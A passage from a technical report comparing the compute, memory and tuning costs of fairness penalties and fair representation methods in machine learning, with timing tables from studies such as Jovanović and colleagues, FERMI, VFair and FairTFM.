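An adversary is a second network, for example one with a single hidden layer of 128 units, and it needs its own forward and backward passes. With gradient reversal, one pass through the adversary trains both it and the encoder. If the adversary instead gets five updates for each encoder update, each round takes six passes through the adversary, five to train it and one to train the encoder. Kim and colleagues use a single sigmoid unit as the adversary, so repeated updates take very little compute.

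A decoder that mirrors the encoder roughly doubles the work. The table gives approximate figures for the bank's network, including the backward pass.

| Addition to the step | Extra multiplications | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty | a few thousand | a few KB |
| Kernel penalty on scores | a few million | 4 MB |
| Kernel penalty on the representation | 800 million | 4 MB |
| Adversary with gradient reversal | 100 million | 1 MB |
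| Adversary with five updates | 610 million | 1 MB |
| Sigmoid unit with five updates | 5 million | a few KB |
| Decoder | 280 million | 3 MB |

Two other designs don't fit neatly in the table. The contrastive method of Gupta and colleagues scores pairs of people within each group, about half a million pairs if the groups are the same size. Fair Normalizing Flows stores two networks, one flow per group. It also needs two passes per person, because finding the density of Z in the other group requires running Z backward through that group's flow.

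The ranking changes with the size of the model. ResNet-18, a standard image network, needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for the forward pass on one 224 × 224 pixel photograph. With a batch of 256 photographs and representations of 512 numbers, a kernel penalty adds less than 0.01% to the computation in a training step. In a large network, another pass through the encoder adds the most computation.

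LAFTR runs an extra forward pass through the encoder if it recomputes Z for the adversary's update after changing the encoder. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), LAFTR took almost 50% longer than plain training, although its adversary had only 65,921 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. The extra passes are a more likely cause than the extra weights.

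Some methods also need a separate gradient for each objective, which requires a second backward pass through the whole network and adds about two-thirds to the work of a plain step. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025) describes one such method, which combines the gradients into one direction that improves all the objectives. The method keeps a running average of each gradient, and each average takes as much memory as another copy of the weights, or about 45 MB for a ResNet-18.

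### Why memory need not grow with the dataset

Suppose the bank trains on 165,546 records from ACSIncome-CA, the Californian part of ACSIncome. The records can stay on disk while the computer loads 1,024 at a time, so one pass through the data takes 162 steps. With ten times as many records, a pass would take ten times as many steps, but each step would use the same memory.

This is no longer true if a penalty has to compare all the records at once. A kernel matrix for the full training set takes

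165,546² × 4 bytes ≈ 110 GB

compared with 4 MB for a batch. Training in batches avoids this because it compares only people who are in the same batch. In one pass, it covers about one in 162 of the possible pairs.

Random Fourier features shrink the full matrix. For KINDER, Mogharabin and colleagues use the standard form

φ(z) = √(2/M) × [cos(ω₁·z + b₁), …, cos(ω_M·z + b_M)]

where each ω is a random vector from a normal distribution and each b is a random shift between 0 and 2π. With M = 1,000 features, the product φ(z)·φ(z′) typically differs from the Gaussian similarity by around 0.03. Storing 1,000 features per record takes 0.66 GB instead of 110 GB.

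For a batch of 1,024, however, 1,000 features per person take as much memory as the kernel matrix, and computing them from the bank's representations takes about 520 million multiplications instead of 800 million. Features save a lot only when there are many more people than features. The computer can also average features across batches, and KINDER's running averages take 8 KB for two groups and 1,000 features. With a kernel matrix, the computer would have to compare each new batch with all the earlier ones.

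Several designs need the whole dataset at once. The exact form of Li and colleagues' Gaussian process version of HSIC uses a matrix over all training records. Decision trees such as FARE usually search the full table for each split, but this is not a problem for ACSIncome-CA because its ten columns take under 7 MB. LEACE, by contrast, can compute its averages and covariances batch by batch.

Other methods could run on batches but may not work properly that way. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven approaches to fair training. Apart from the paper's own, they either lacked code for training in batches or had no proof that such training would converge.

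### The hidden cost of small groups

A batch has to be large enough to measure unfairness, and small groups make that expensive. If a group makes up 5% of the data, a random batch of 128 contains about 6 of its members. For a true approval rate of one half, the standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 6.4) ≈ 0.20

A batch of 1,024 contains about 51 members of the group, and the standard error is 0.07. Equalized odds further divides the group by label. All the standard errors in the table are for a true rate of one half, on the assumption that a quarter of the group repays.

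| Batch size | Group members | Standard error of approval rate | Repayers in the group | Standard error of true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.4 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| 256 | 12.8 | 0.14 | 3.2 | 0.28 |
| 1,024 | 51.2 | 0.07 | 12.8 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 204.8 | 0.03 | 51.2 | 0.07 |

At a batch size of 128, about one batch in five has no repayers from the group, so the true-positive gap is undefined for that batch. Halving the gap's standard error takes four times as many people, and activation memory grows in proportion. If a network needs 50 MB of activations per photograph, a batch of 128 takes 6.4 GB and a batch of 1,024 takes eight times as much, 51 GB. The penalty itself may need only a few kilobytes, but estimating it accurately can require the larger batch.

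Small batches also change what the penalty rewards. If the penalty is the square of the gap in average scores, its average over random batches is

(true gap)² + σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores in a group and n is the number of its members in the batch. Suppose the two groups have equal average scores and σ = 0.25 in both. With a 5% group and batches of 128, the penalty still averages 0.010, as if there were a real gap of 0.10. Training can lower it by pulling the small group's scores closer together, which makes them less informative. With batches of 1,024, the same model looks as if it had a gap of only 0.04.

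Tang, Hosseini and colleagues tested batch size in *FairNVT* (2026), a method that trains small added layers on a frozen image model and penalizes the parity gap. They compared batches of 256 and 64 on CelebA. With "smiling" as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute, the groups were 57% and 43% of the training data. The smaller batches lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 92.6% and barely changed the parity gap (9.1 to 8.5 points). With "big nose" as the label and age as the sensitive attribute, the groups were 77% and 23%. The smaller batches lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.5% and the parity gap from 22.9 to 14.8 points.

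Tang and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because the predictions moved closer to random guessing. But balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for random guesses, fell only from 71.5% to 71.3%, so their figures give this little support. The smaller batches may instead have made the penalty act more strongly.

Gradient accumulation, a common way to train with less memory, adds up the gradients from several small batches before updating the weights. This gives the same prediction gradient as one large batch, as long as the network treats each example separately. But the computer still measures the gap within each small batch, so the estimates are as noisy as before.

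A larger batch can also reduce performance. In the benchmark that timed LAFTR, plain training reached 86.5% to 86.6% accuracy on CelebA with batches of 32 to 1,024. On Fitz17k, a much smaller set of skin photographs, the main performance score fell from 90.6 with batches of 32 to 87.0 with batches of 1,024. The effects on fairness were small and inconsistent, but these runs had no fairness penalty that depended on the batch.

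### The MinDiff study

An early warning about batch size came from *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022), which tested MinDiff, a penalty in the fairness toolkit of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. MinDiff penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups' scores among people with a positive label, so it targets equal opportunity. The study trained models of different sizes, with batches of 8, 32 and 128, on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is the sensitive attribute.

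On CelebA, the label was blond hair and the sensitive attribute was sex. About 15% of the people were blond, and 6% of the blond people were men, so a random batch of 128 would contain about one blond man. In a small model, MinDiff cut the gap in false-negative rates from 48.8 to 37.1 points. In the largest model, the gap went from 42.5 to 41.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

A large network can fit every training label. It then makes no mistakes on the training data for either group, so a penalty on the gap in error rates is zero and stops acting, even though a gap remains on new data. A demographic parity penalty doesn't have this problem, because a model that fits every label reproduces the difference in base rates between the groups.

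In Veldanda and colleagues' experiments with MinDiff, smaller batches helped only in models near the size at which the network can just fit the training data. Small batches make fitting harder, so the penalty keeps working in slightly larger models. Batch size made no noticeable difference in much smaller or much larger models. The abstract's claim that MinDiff is "very sensitive" to batch size in models too small to fit the training data is therefore broader than the results support. In large models, stopping training early or preventing the prediction loss from reaching zero helped more.

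A later analysis, *Correcting Overparameterization Effects in Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposes replacing the constraint of strict equality on the training data with a target that lets the model overcompensate for the bias.

### Getting more from a small batch

The simplest remedy is to balance the groups in each batch. With 64 people from each group in a batch of 128, the standard error of the gap is about 0.09, compared with 0.20 for a random batch when one group makes up 5% of the data. Memory use is the same. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that balanced batches made models fairer on test data from Adult and COMPAS, with both gap and HSIC penalties. *FairBatch*, an earlier method, also chose batches to improve fairness and could fine-tune models that had already been trained.

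Balanced batches don't match the population, so the bank has to give each person in the 5% group a weight of 0.1 and everyone else a weight of 1.9 to keep the prediction loss unchanged on average. Training also reuses the small group's records far more often, which risks overfitting to them. With 10,000 records, it goes through the group's 500 members in 8 batches but needs 148 to get through everyone else.

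Another option is to keep the group shares the same in every batch. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this to enforce fairness in each batch, as long as batches are large enough to include every group. A strict limit can restrict the model too much in very small batches. If a batch has one person from group B, requiring a gap of zero forces that person's score to equal group A's average. For predictions in small batches, the method therefore lets individual batches break the limit and controls the average violation over many batches.

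Running averages include information from earlier batches. If each new batch gets a weight of 0.1 in the average, a standard error of 0.20 falls to about 0.05, provided the model changes slowly. KINDER and FairSplit both use running averages, and FairSplit uses them to track the average embedding of each label and group. The drawback is that older batches reflect earlier versions of the model.

Lowy and colleagues' method, FERMI, changes the formula so that noise in the batches cancels out. Its penalty, the exponential Rényi mutual information, is

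Σ P(ŷ, s)² / (P(ŷ) P(s)) − 1

summed over every combination of prediction and group. The difficulty is the square, because the average of squared estimates is larger than the square of their average. FERMI relies on an identity that, for a single number g, is

g² = max over w of (2wg − w²)

Suppose the true gap is 0.4 and two batches give estimates of 0.6 and 0.2. Their squares average 0.20, but the true squared gap is 0.16. With w = 0.4 and g as the batch estimate, the expression 2wg − w² gives 0.32 and 0, which average 0.16. Training updates w along with the model. In the full method, w is a small matrix with one entry for each pair of group and class, so it takes almost no memory. The group shares need to be counted only once, over the whole dataset.

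Lowy and colleagues proved that this converges for any batch size, even one, to a point where the gradient of the objective is nearly zero. However, it may need more steps. The bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows as 1/ε⁵, where ε is how close to zero the gradient must be, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 32.

The FERMI paper also reports logistic regressions trained on Adult with batches of 1 to 64. With batches of 4, FERMI nearly matched its full-batch results. With batches of 1, the rival methods did no better than randomly replacing some of the model's predictions with the more common label. Logistic regression is a simple test, though, and the proof for larger models guarantees only that training settles at some point, which may not be the best one.

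## How long do the methods take, and how much memory do they use, on large datasets?

How long a full training run takes depends on the time per step, the number of steps and the quality of the code. Jovanović and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, timing five ways to learn a fair representation as the dataset grew. They did not time any fairness penalties, so the evidence on penalties comes from other studies on other machines.

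### Five representation methods on up to 2.6 million records

The experiment used the 165,546 training records of ACSIncome-CA, then the same records repeated 4 and 16 times. Every method ran on one core of an Intel i9-7900X processor. All except FARE also had a graphics card (GPU), an NVIDIA 1080 Ti with 12 GB of memory. Each method ran with only one combination of settings.

The five methods are FARE, which uses a decision tree; FNF, which uses invertible encoders; FCRL, which is contrastive; sIPM-LFR, which has a one-unit adversary; and CVIB, a 2018 method by Moyer and colleagues that limits the information about S in Z without an adversary.

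| Method | 165,546 records | 662,184 records | 2,648,736 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 3 s | 11 s | 55 s |
| FNF | 19 min | 1 h 10 min | 4 h 15 min |
| CVIB | 42 min | 2 h 54 min | 11 h 30 min |
| FCRL | 57 min | 3 h 51 min | 15 h 38 min |
| sIPM-LFR | 23 min | 1 h 35 min | out of memory |

At the largest dataset size, FARE was about 280 times as fast as FNF and 1,000 times as fast as FCRL. It builds one tree by sorting and counting records, while the other methods train neural networks over many passes through the data.

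When the data grew about 16-fold, the times for FCRL and CVIB grew by about the same factor and FNF's grew 13-fold, as expected if each method makes a fixed number of passes through the data. FARE's time grew 18-fold, slightly more than the data, but was still under a minute.

The experiment probably overstates how fast training time grows on real data. The extra records are exact copies, so 50 passes through 16 copies equal 800 passes through the original data. With 16 times as many different records, a developer could often make fewer passes. If the number of passes stayed the same, training on the US-wide version of ACSIncome, which has 1,429,070 training records, would take about 8 hours with FCRL and about half a minute with FARE.

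The times probably cover only learning the representation. Jovanović and colleagues tested each representation by training a neural network on it, and FARE's 3 seconds would leave little time for that. Anyone who uses the representation also has to train a head. The experiment did not include plain training, so it doesn't show how much of the 19 to 57 minutes is due to fairness rather than to training a network of that size.

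The long running times come from training neural networks, which some representation methods avoid. LEACE, for instance, needs only averages and covariances. Xu and Strohmer (2023), in *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier*, move each group's data toward a common distribution with an affine map, which multiplies each record by a matrix and adds a shift. They report that these maps are efficient to compute even for data with many columns.

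### Does the memory belong to the method or the data?

Jovanović and colleagues also recorded ordinary memory (RAM) and GPU memory use. The table gives both in gigabytes for 1, 4 and 16 copies of the data.

| Method | RAM, 1 copy | RAM, 4 | RAM, 16 | GPU, 1 copy | GPU, 4 | GPU, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | 2.6 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FNF | 2.3 | 4.3 | 11.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| CVIB | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
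| FCRL | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| sIPM-LFR | 3.1 | 7.4 | over 24.5 | 2.0 | 6.4 | over 12 |

GPU memory grew with dataset size for all four neural methods, even though training in batches should take the same memory at any size. The code most likely kept the training data on the GPU.

FCRL and CVIB have different objectives, but they used the same amount of memory at every dataset size. GPU memory rose by 0.5 GB for each extra copy of the data, which is about 3,000 bytes per record, or 750 numbers of 4 bytes each. ACSIncome has only ten columns, but some, such as occupation and place of birth, have hundreds of possible values. Neural networks usually receive a separate column of zeros and ones for each value, so 750 numbers per record is plausible if the whole dataset was stored in that form. RAM barely changed, which also suggests that the extra copies were on the GPU.

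Jovanović and colleagues do not explain why memory use grows, so it is only an inference that the whole dataset is held on the GPU. If so, keeping the records in RAM or on disk and sending one batch at a time to the GPU would avoid the growth. A batch of 1,024 records would take about 3 MB. Extending the straight line back to zero copies of the data suggests that FCRL and CVIB would then need about 0.7 GB of GPU memory, whatever the size of the dataset. With the data on the GPU, the 12 GB card would fill up at about 3.7 million records.

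FNF's RAM use grew by roughly 0.6 GB per copy, while its GPU memory use only doubled over the experiment, so it seems to keep most of its data in RAM.

For sIPM-LFR, both kinds of memory grew by about 1.4 to 1.5 GB per copy, three times as fast as FCRL's GPU memory. At that rate, 16 copies would need about 24 GB of GPU memory, twice what the card had. The method's objective doesn't require this growth, because its fairness term is a difference between two group averages, which can be estimated from batches. The failure therefore comes from this implementation, and a different one might well finish.

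FARE doesn't need a GPU, but with 16 copies it used more RAM than FCRL or CVIB. Much of that RAM use is probably avoidable, because the tree treats each category as an integer, and ten columns of integers for 2.6 million people take only about 110 MB. Jovanović and colleagues do not see RAM as an obstacle, since many modern systems have a few hundred gigabytes.

A method that really needs all the records at once is harder to fix. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, tried to run two existing fair regression methods on the Adult dataset with a 24 GB GPU. Neither method was designed to train on batches, and both ran out of memory. Adult is small by modern standards, with 48,842 records, but a matrix of their pairwise similarities takes 9.5 GB, and a method may need several.

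### How long fairness penalties take

Buyl and colleagues compared the running times of their fairrets on ACSIncome with those of plain training and three earlier methods. They trained on 80% of the 195,665-record version, making 100 passes in batches of 4,096, or about 3,900 steps. They warn that neither their code nor the code for the earlier methods was optimized for speed, so the measured differences reflect the implementations as well as the penalties.

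In theory, a larger network makes plain training slower but doesn't increase the time the penalty adds, because the penalty and the prediction loss share one backward pass.

The type of penalty still affects training time. In a small network, the search inside a projection fairret can take longer than the rest of the training step. Buyl and colleagues found that limiting the search to ten iterations made training much faster and gave a slightly lower demographic parity violation than longer searches.

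All of the paper's experiments, including preliminary and failed ones, took about 100 hours per CPU on a server with a 12-core processor. They covered four datasets, several penalties and criteria, a range of penalty weights and repeated random seeds, for a total of well over a thousand training runs. Even if "per CPU" means per core, an average run took at most about an hour on one core.

A broader comparison ranks penalties in the middle. Jones, Hickey and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms*, timed 28 combinations of models and fairness methods on an Intel Xeon processor. From fastest to slowest, the order was:

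1. plain models, and plain models trained on pre-processed data
2. neural networks with a fairness penalty
3. methods that train under a fairness constraint or retrain a model repeatedly

The slowest category included a method that repeatedly retrained boosted trees and took about 50 seconds or more on average. A constrained version of Zafar and colleagues' logistic regression sometimes took over 100 seconds because it got stuck trying to satisfy its constraint.

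Pre-processing came first, but this ranking is weak evidence about fair representations because none of the pre-processing methods in the study trained an encoder. They reweighted records, adjusted the features or selected a subset of them. Jones and colleagues excluded algorithms that lacked a single setting to control fairness or whose code was hard to use, and they left out Zemel and colleagues' method.

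The gap between the first two categories may also have little to do with fairness. The penalized models were neural networks, while the plain models included logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines, but no neural network. Part of the extra time therefore comes from training a neural network. The datasets were small, too. The largest was Adult, and the study trained on only 20% of it, or about 9,800 records.

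### A method that doubles the time

Wang and colleagues compared their method, VFair, with plain training on the same machine, which had one NVIDIA RTX 3090. VFair doesn't use the sensitive attribute. It reduces the standard deviation of the prediction losses without letting the average loss rise. This is meant to make the loss similar for every person, so any group should have a similar average loss.

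The task was to make predictions about law students. The other two methods, DRO and ARL, also train without S. DRO gives more weight to people with large losses, and ARL uses an adversary to choose the weights.

| Method | Time | Compared with plain training |
|---|---|---|
| DRO | 243.5 s | 0.70 |
| Plain training | 349.4 s | 1.00 |
| ARL | 640.1 s | 1.83 |
| VFair | 677.6 s | 1.94 |

VFair takes almost twice as long because it computes separate gradients for the average and the standard deviation of the loss, then combines them so that reducing the standard deviation doesn't undo progress on the average. The second backward pass adds about two-thirds more work per step. The remaining difference could come from combining the gradients and other bookkeeping, which take up a larger share of the time in a small network like this one, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

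VFair's doubling is more relevant to methods that balance several gradients. It does not apply to an ordinary fairness penalty, which needs only one backward pass.

DRO finished 30% sooner than plain training, although it should need at least as much arithmetic per step. Wang and colleagues don't explain this. Whatever the cause, the other ratios could be off by a similar amount.

### Energy use

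Running time gives a rough upper limit on energy use. NVIDIA rates the 1080 Ti at 250 watts, so the card would have used at most 3.9 kilowatt-hours during FCRL's run of 15 hours and 38 minutes. Intel rates the i9-7900X at 140 watts, so the processor would have used at most about 0.002 kilowatt-hours during FARE's 55 seconds. FCRL probably used much less than its limit, because small networks rarely keep a GPU fully occupied.

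De Martino, Voria and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the impact of bias mitigation algorithms on the sustainability*, benchmarked the algorithms on social sustainability (including fairness), environmental sustainability (including computation and energy use) and economic sustainability. They found that every algorithm affected the three differently, so a developer who chooses one for its fairness may have to accept higher energy use or business costs. This is a reason to measure each algorithm's energy use, but it doesn't show that fairness penalties or fair representations use less energy.

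For large language models, the computation a method needs depends mainly on whether it requires more training. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) examined nine published methods for reducing bias in language models and divided them into projection-based and training-based ones. A projection such as LEACE's needs only one pass of the data through a trained model. A training-based method needs many forward and backward passes, which in a large model use far more energy than the fairness calculation itself.

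### Few papers report costs

The 2026 review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* concludes that computational efficiency is "rarely treated as a first-order concern" in work on methods that combine group fairness with individual fairness (similar treatment of similar people). This finding may not apply to the many methods that deal with group fairness alone.

The review summarizes what 16 works report about their computational demands. Only five give even approximate running times, six give a general description such as "expensive," and five give no information. Just one of the 16 systematically analyzes the trade-offs between fairness, accuracy and computation. Its method reweights training records by how much each contributes to fairness, and its benchmarks took 0.03 to 453 seconds.

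Three of the five works that give running times cover representation learning. Zemel and colleagues' original method takes seconds to minutes but scales poorly with the number of records. DualFair, a contrastive method from 2023, can take several hours because it trains a generative model and compares many pairs of people. An adversarial method from 2024 takes an estimated 30 to 45 minutes on Adult and 45 to 60 minutes on COMPAS.

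The adversarial method took longer on COMPAS, which has about 7,000 records, than on Adult, which has 48,842. With neural methods, the number of passes over the data, the batch size and the size of the network can easily affect running time more than the size of the dataset does.

### What carries over between studies

Running times from different papers can't be reliably combined into one ranking. Wang and colleagues' plain training took 349 seconds and FNF took 19 minutes on ACSIncome-CA, but the two runs used different graphics cards, networks, datasets and numbers of steps. The roughly threefold difference therefore doesn't show how much slower FNF is than plain training.

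Even on the same dataset, the number of training steps can account for most of a difference in running time. With Buyl and colleagues' settings, 100 passes through ACSIncome-CA would take about 4,100 steps. If FCRL had taken that many steps in its 57 minutes, each one would have lasted 0.8 seconds. A step with a small network on a GPU normally takes milliseconds, so FCRL almost certainly took many more steps. A penalized model trained with Buyl and colleagues' settings would probably finish much sooner than FCRL did, but so would FCRL with those settings, though it might not learn a good representation.

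Training times relative to plain training on the same machine are more useful than absolute times, because they depend less on the hardware. VFair took 1.94 times as long as plain training, and LAFTR took almost 1.5 times as long in the 2026 vision benchmark. These ratios still depend on network size, because the same adversary adds proportionally less work to a larger network.

The way costs grow with dataset size also generalizes fairly well. With the number of passes and the batch size fixed, the time for a neural method grows in proportion to the number of records, whether it uses a penalty or learns a representation.

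The bank can therefore estimate training times without a full experiment. It could time a few hundred steps of plain training, a penalty and a representation method on its own machine, with the same encoder and batch size, then multiply each time per step by the number of steps it plans to run. For the representation method, it would add the time to train a head. FARE has no training steps, so the bank could build the tree on its full dataset, since building one took less than a minute for 2.6 million records.

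## How do tuning and reuse change the total cost?

The running times so far are for single runs with one setting each. A bank has to train many more models, because it can't tell in advance which penalty weight λ will give an acceptable gap and acceptable accuracy. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) say in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* that tracing the whole trade-off curve this way can require training hundreds or thousands of models.

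### What a sweep costs

The fairness benchmark by Han and colleagues took 45,079 training runs and 14,428 GPU hours, or about 19 minutes per run. This average includes both small tables and large sets of photographs, so a run on a small table such as Adult probably took much less.

Researchers comparing these methods tried 14 weights for a penalty on the mean gap, 15 for an HSIC penalty and 10 for LAFTR on each dataset. At 19 minutes per run, 14 weights take about 4.5 hours. Repeating each weight with ten random seeds would take about 45 hours. Some repetition is necessary because the fairness measures varied much more between runs than accuracy did.

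For most methods, a higher fairness weight generally gave a smaller fairness gap. The bank can therefore start in the middle of the range of weights and halve the range after each run, which takes about 4 runs instead of 14 if the noise is small. This doesn't work for an adversary that takes the predictions as input, because its results in the benchmark showed no consistent pattern. On a dataset of toxic comments, changing the weights had no effect on the demographic parity gap, so a sweep there would be wasted effort.

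The size of the test set limits how fine a sweep is worth running. Taufiq and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in a model's measured accuracy. With n test records and 95% confidence, the error is at most

√(ln(40) / 2n)

For 2,000 records, the bound is 3 points. It is conservative, but a bank with a test set of that size has little reason to train ten more models to choose between settings that differ by half a point.

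Representation methods often have more settings to tune. Jovanović and colleagues varied two weights for CVIB and measured 42 minutes for one run, so a grid of ten values for each weight would take 100 runs, or 70 hours. Their own method, FARE, has four main settings: the weight on fairness when the tree chooses its splits, the maximum number of cells, the minimum number of people in a cell, and the share of data held out for the certificate. A grid with 10, 5, 4 and 4 values needs 800 trees, which take 40 minutes to build at 3 seconds each. Training a head on each tree would take longer than building the trees, but the bank could first discard any tree whose cells separate the groups too well.

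### A break-even point

A fairness penalty produces a model for one task, while a representation can serve several. Suppose the bank has T tasks and tries L settings for each method. If training one penalized model takes p minutes, the penalty route takes

T × L × p

If training an encoder takes e minutes and training a head takes h, the representation route takes

L × (e + T × h)

This includes a head for every task on every encoder, so the bank can compare every combination. The table uses made-up values of p = 10, e = 60, h = 1 and L = 10.

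| Tasks | Penalties | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 min | 610 min |
| 6 | 600 min | 660 min |
| 7 | 700 min | 670 min |
| 20 | 2,000 min | 800 min |

The representation method takes less total time from the seventh task onward. In general, it takes less time when T is greater than e / (p − h), if a head trains faster than a penalized model. L cancels out of this formula, so a longer sweep doesn't move the break-even point if both methods try the same number of settings. If the representation method has two weights to tune and needs 30 settings instead of 10, the break-even point moves to the 26th task.

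The result also depends heavily on e. If the encoder trains in seconds, as FARE does, the representation route takes less total time from the first task. When p is close to h, as it may be for small networks, the representation route needs many more tasks before it saves time.

### Can one encoder serve every task?

The formula assumes that at least one of the L encoders works well enough for each task. Jovanović and colleagues tested reuse on the Health data, with age as the sensitive attribute. They trained a varied set of encoders with each method, then trained heads to predict five conditions that the encoders had not been trained to predict. For each task, they reported the highest accuracy among the heads whose demographic parity gap stayed under a limit.

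The table uses the dataset's codes for the conditions. A dash means that no representation from that method met the limit.

| Task | FARE, gap ≤ 30 points | FARE, ≤ 20 | FARE, ≤ 5 | FCRL, ≤ 5 | FNF, ≤ 5 | sIPM-LFR, ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISCHRT | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.6% |
| NEUMENT | 73.2% | 73.2% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 71.7% | – |
| ARTHSPIN | 74.4% | 74.4% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 68.5% | – |
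| METAB3 | 74.0% | 69.8% | 66.1% | 65.3% | – | – |
| MSC2A3 | 71.3% | 67.4% | 63.0% | – | – | – |

FARE was the only method to meet the 5-point limit on all five tasks, but on the last two it was about 8 points less accurate than it was with the 30-point limit. Other methods often did better with looser limits. For example, sIPM-LFR reached 78.3% on ARTHSPIN with a 20-point limit. Accuracy on MISCHRT hardly changed, but this is weak evidence of successful reuse because two methods scored exactly 78.6%, which is probably the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer.

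The FARE results at the 5-point limit must also have come from at least three different encoders. FARE's certificate is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the gap of any head trained on a representation, so it depends on the encoder and not on the task. The certificates at this limit were 57 points for MISCHRT, 43 for NEUMENT and 12 for each of the other three tasks.

Choosing a different encoder for each task adds no training time, because the formula already includes a head for every task on every encoder. But if the bank wants to publish one representation for teams whose tasks it doesn't know, that encoder has to be strict enough for the hardest task, which lowers accuracy for every team.

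With ten tasks and the values above, the penalty approach takes 1,000 minutes and the representation approach takes 700. Each task that no encoder can serve needs its own penalized model, which adds 100 minutes, so three such tasks cancel the 300-minute saving.

### A foundation model that needs no fitting

Using an encoder already trained by someone else can also reduce the cost. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many different tables. The bank gives it labeled records, called the context, along with the new applicants' records. The model uses the context to predict the applicants' labels without changing its weights.

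Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, built a version called FairTFM that also aims at group fairness. They pretrained it on 300,000 artificial tables, choosing one column in each at random as the sensitive attribute. One head predicted the label, and another predicted the sensitive attribute through a gradient reversal layer, which pushed the shared network to hide that attribute.

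The bank only has to mark which column of the context is sensitive, and it doesn't need to know the sex or race of new applicants. But it needs a new pass through the network for each task, because the context includes that task's labels.

Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from US census data, one for each combination of five labels, three sensitive attributes and eight states. The table shows average results, with gaps in percentage points. The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

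| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5, a foundation model without a fairness objective | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| XGBoost, a set of boosted decision trees | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 71.1% | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |

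With λ = 0.7, FairTFM was about as accurate as logistic regression and had smaller gaps. It was about 4 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5, but much of that difference probably comes from its small network. On ten of the tasks, the same network pretrained without the fairness parts was about as accurate as FairTFM.

Kenfack and colleagues also used FairTFM only as an encoder, training new classifiers on its embeddings to predict income in Alabama. They compared it with Zemel and colleagues' prototype method and with Correlation Remover, which removes linear relationships between the features and S. They fitted each of these two methods with 19 settings for each sensitive attribute, while FairTFM needed no fitting. FairTFM gave better trade-offs than the prototypes. Correlation Remover made XGBoost less fair and worked best with logistic regression, which is linear. The comparison included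 no neural methods for learning fair representations, such as LAFTR or FCRL.

A third test covered 12 tasks from six other datasets. The baseline was XGBoost with exponentiated gradient, a method that enforces a limit on unfairness by training a randomized combination of models. Kenfack and colleagues tried 11 limits for each of three fairness criteria on every task, with three seeds, so the baseline took 11 × 3 × 12 × 3 = 1,188 fits. The baseline's smallest average parity gap was 6.2 points, with 77.7% accuracy. FairTFM with λ = 0.7 had a gap of 4.9 points and 75.2% accuracy.

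The baseline seems to have been working poorly. Changing its limit from 0.01 to 0.90 should have had a large effect, but the parity gap was 6.8 points at one end and 6.6 at the other. The fairness comparison therefore probably understates what a well-tuned constraint can do, though the 1,188 fits still show how quickly a sweep grows.

FairTFM still requires a sweep over λ, because each value needs its own pretrained model. The results in the table come from separate models. However, the developer does this pretraining only once, and Kenfack and colleagues have released their pretrained models. Large datasets may be a bigger obstacle. The tests used tables of about 3,500 to 12,000 records, and attention between rows normally compares every pair of records in the context. A context with all 165,546 training records of ACSIncome-CA would need about 270 times as many comparisons as one with 10,000.

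### Training once and choosing the trade-off later

The penalty method can also avoid most of the sweep over λ. Taufiq and colleagues adapted a technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO), which makes λ an extra input to the network. A small second network turns λ into scales and shifts for the outputs of the hidden layers. Training uses random values of λ, so the model learns to handle the whole range. The bank can then trace the trade-off curve by entering different values of λ. Taufiq and colleagues estimate that this cuts the computation at least tenfold.

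Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, introduced YODO, which stores two complete sets of weights, one trained for accuracy and one for fairness. The model in use is a mixture:

weights = (1 − α) × accuracy weights + α × fairness weights

Training mixes two sets of weights, one for accuracy and one for fairness, with α as the fairness set's share. For each mini-batch, the computer draws α at random between 0 and 1, builds the mixture and multiplies the fairness penalty by α. For example, a weight that is 0.2 in the accuracy set and 0.6 in the fairness set is 0.3 at α = 0.25. This produces a line of models between the two sets.

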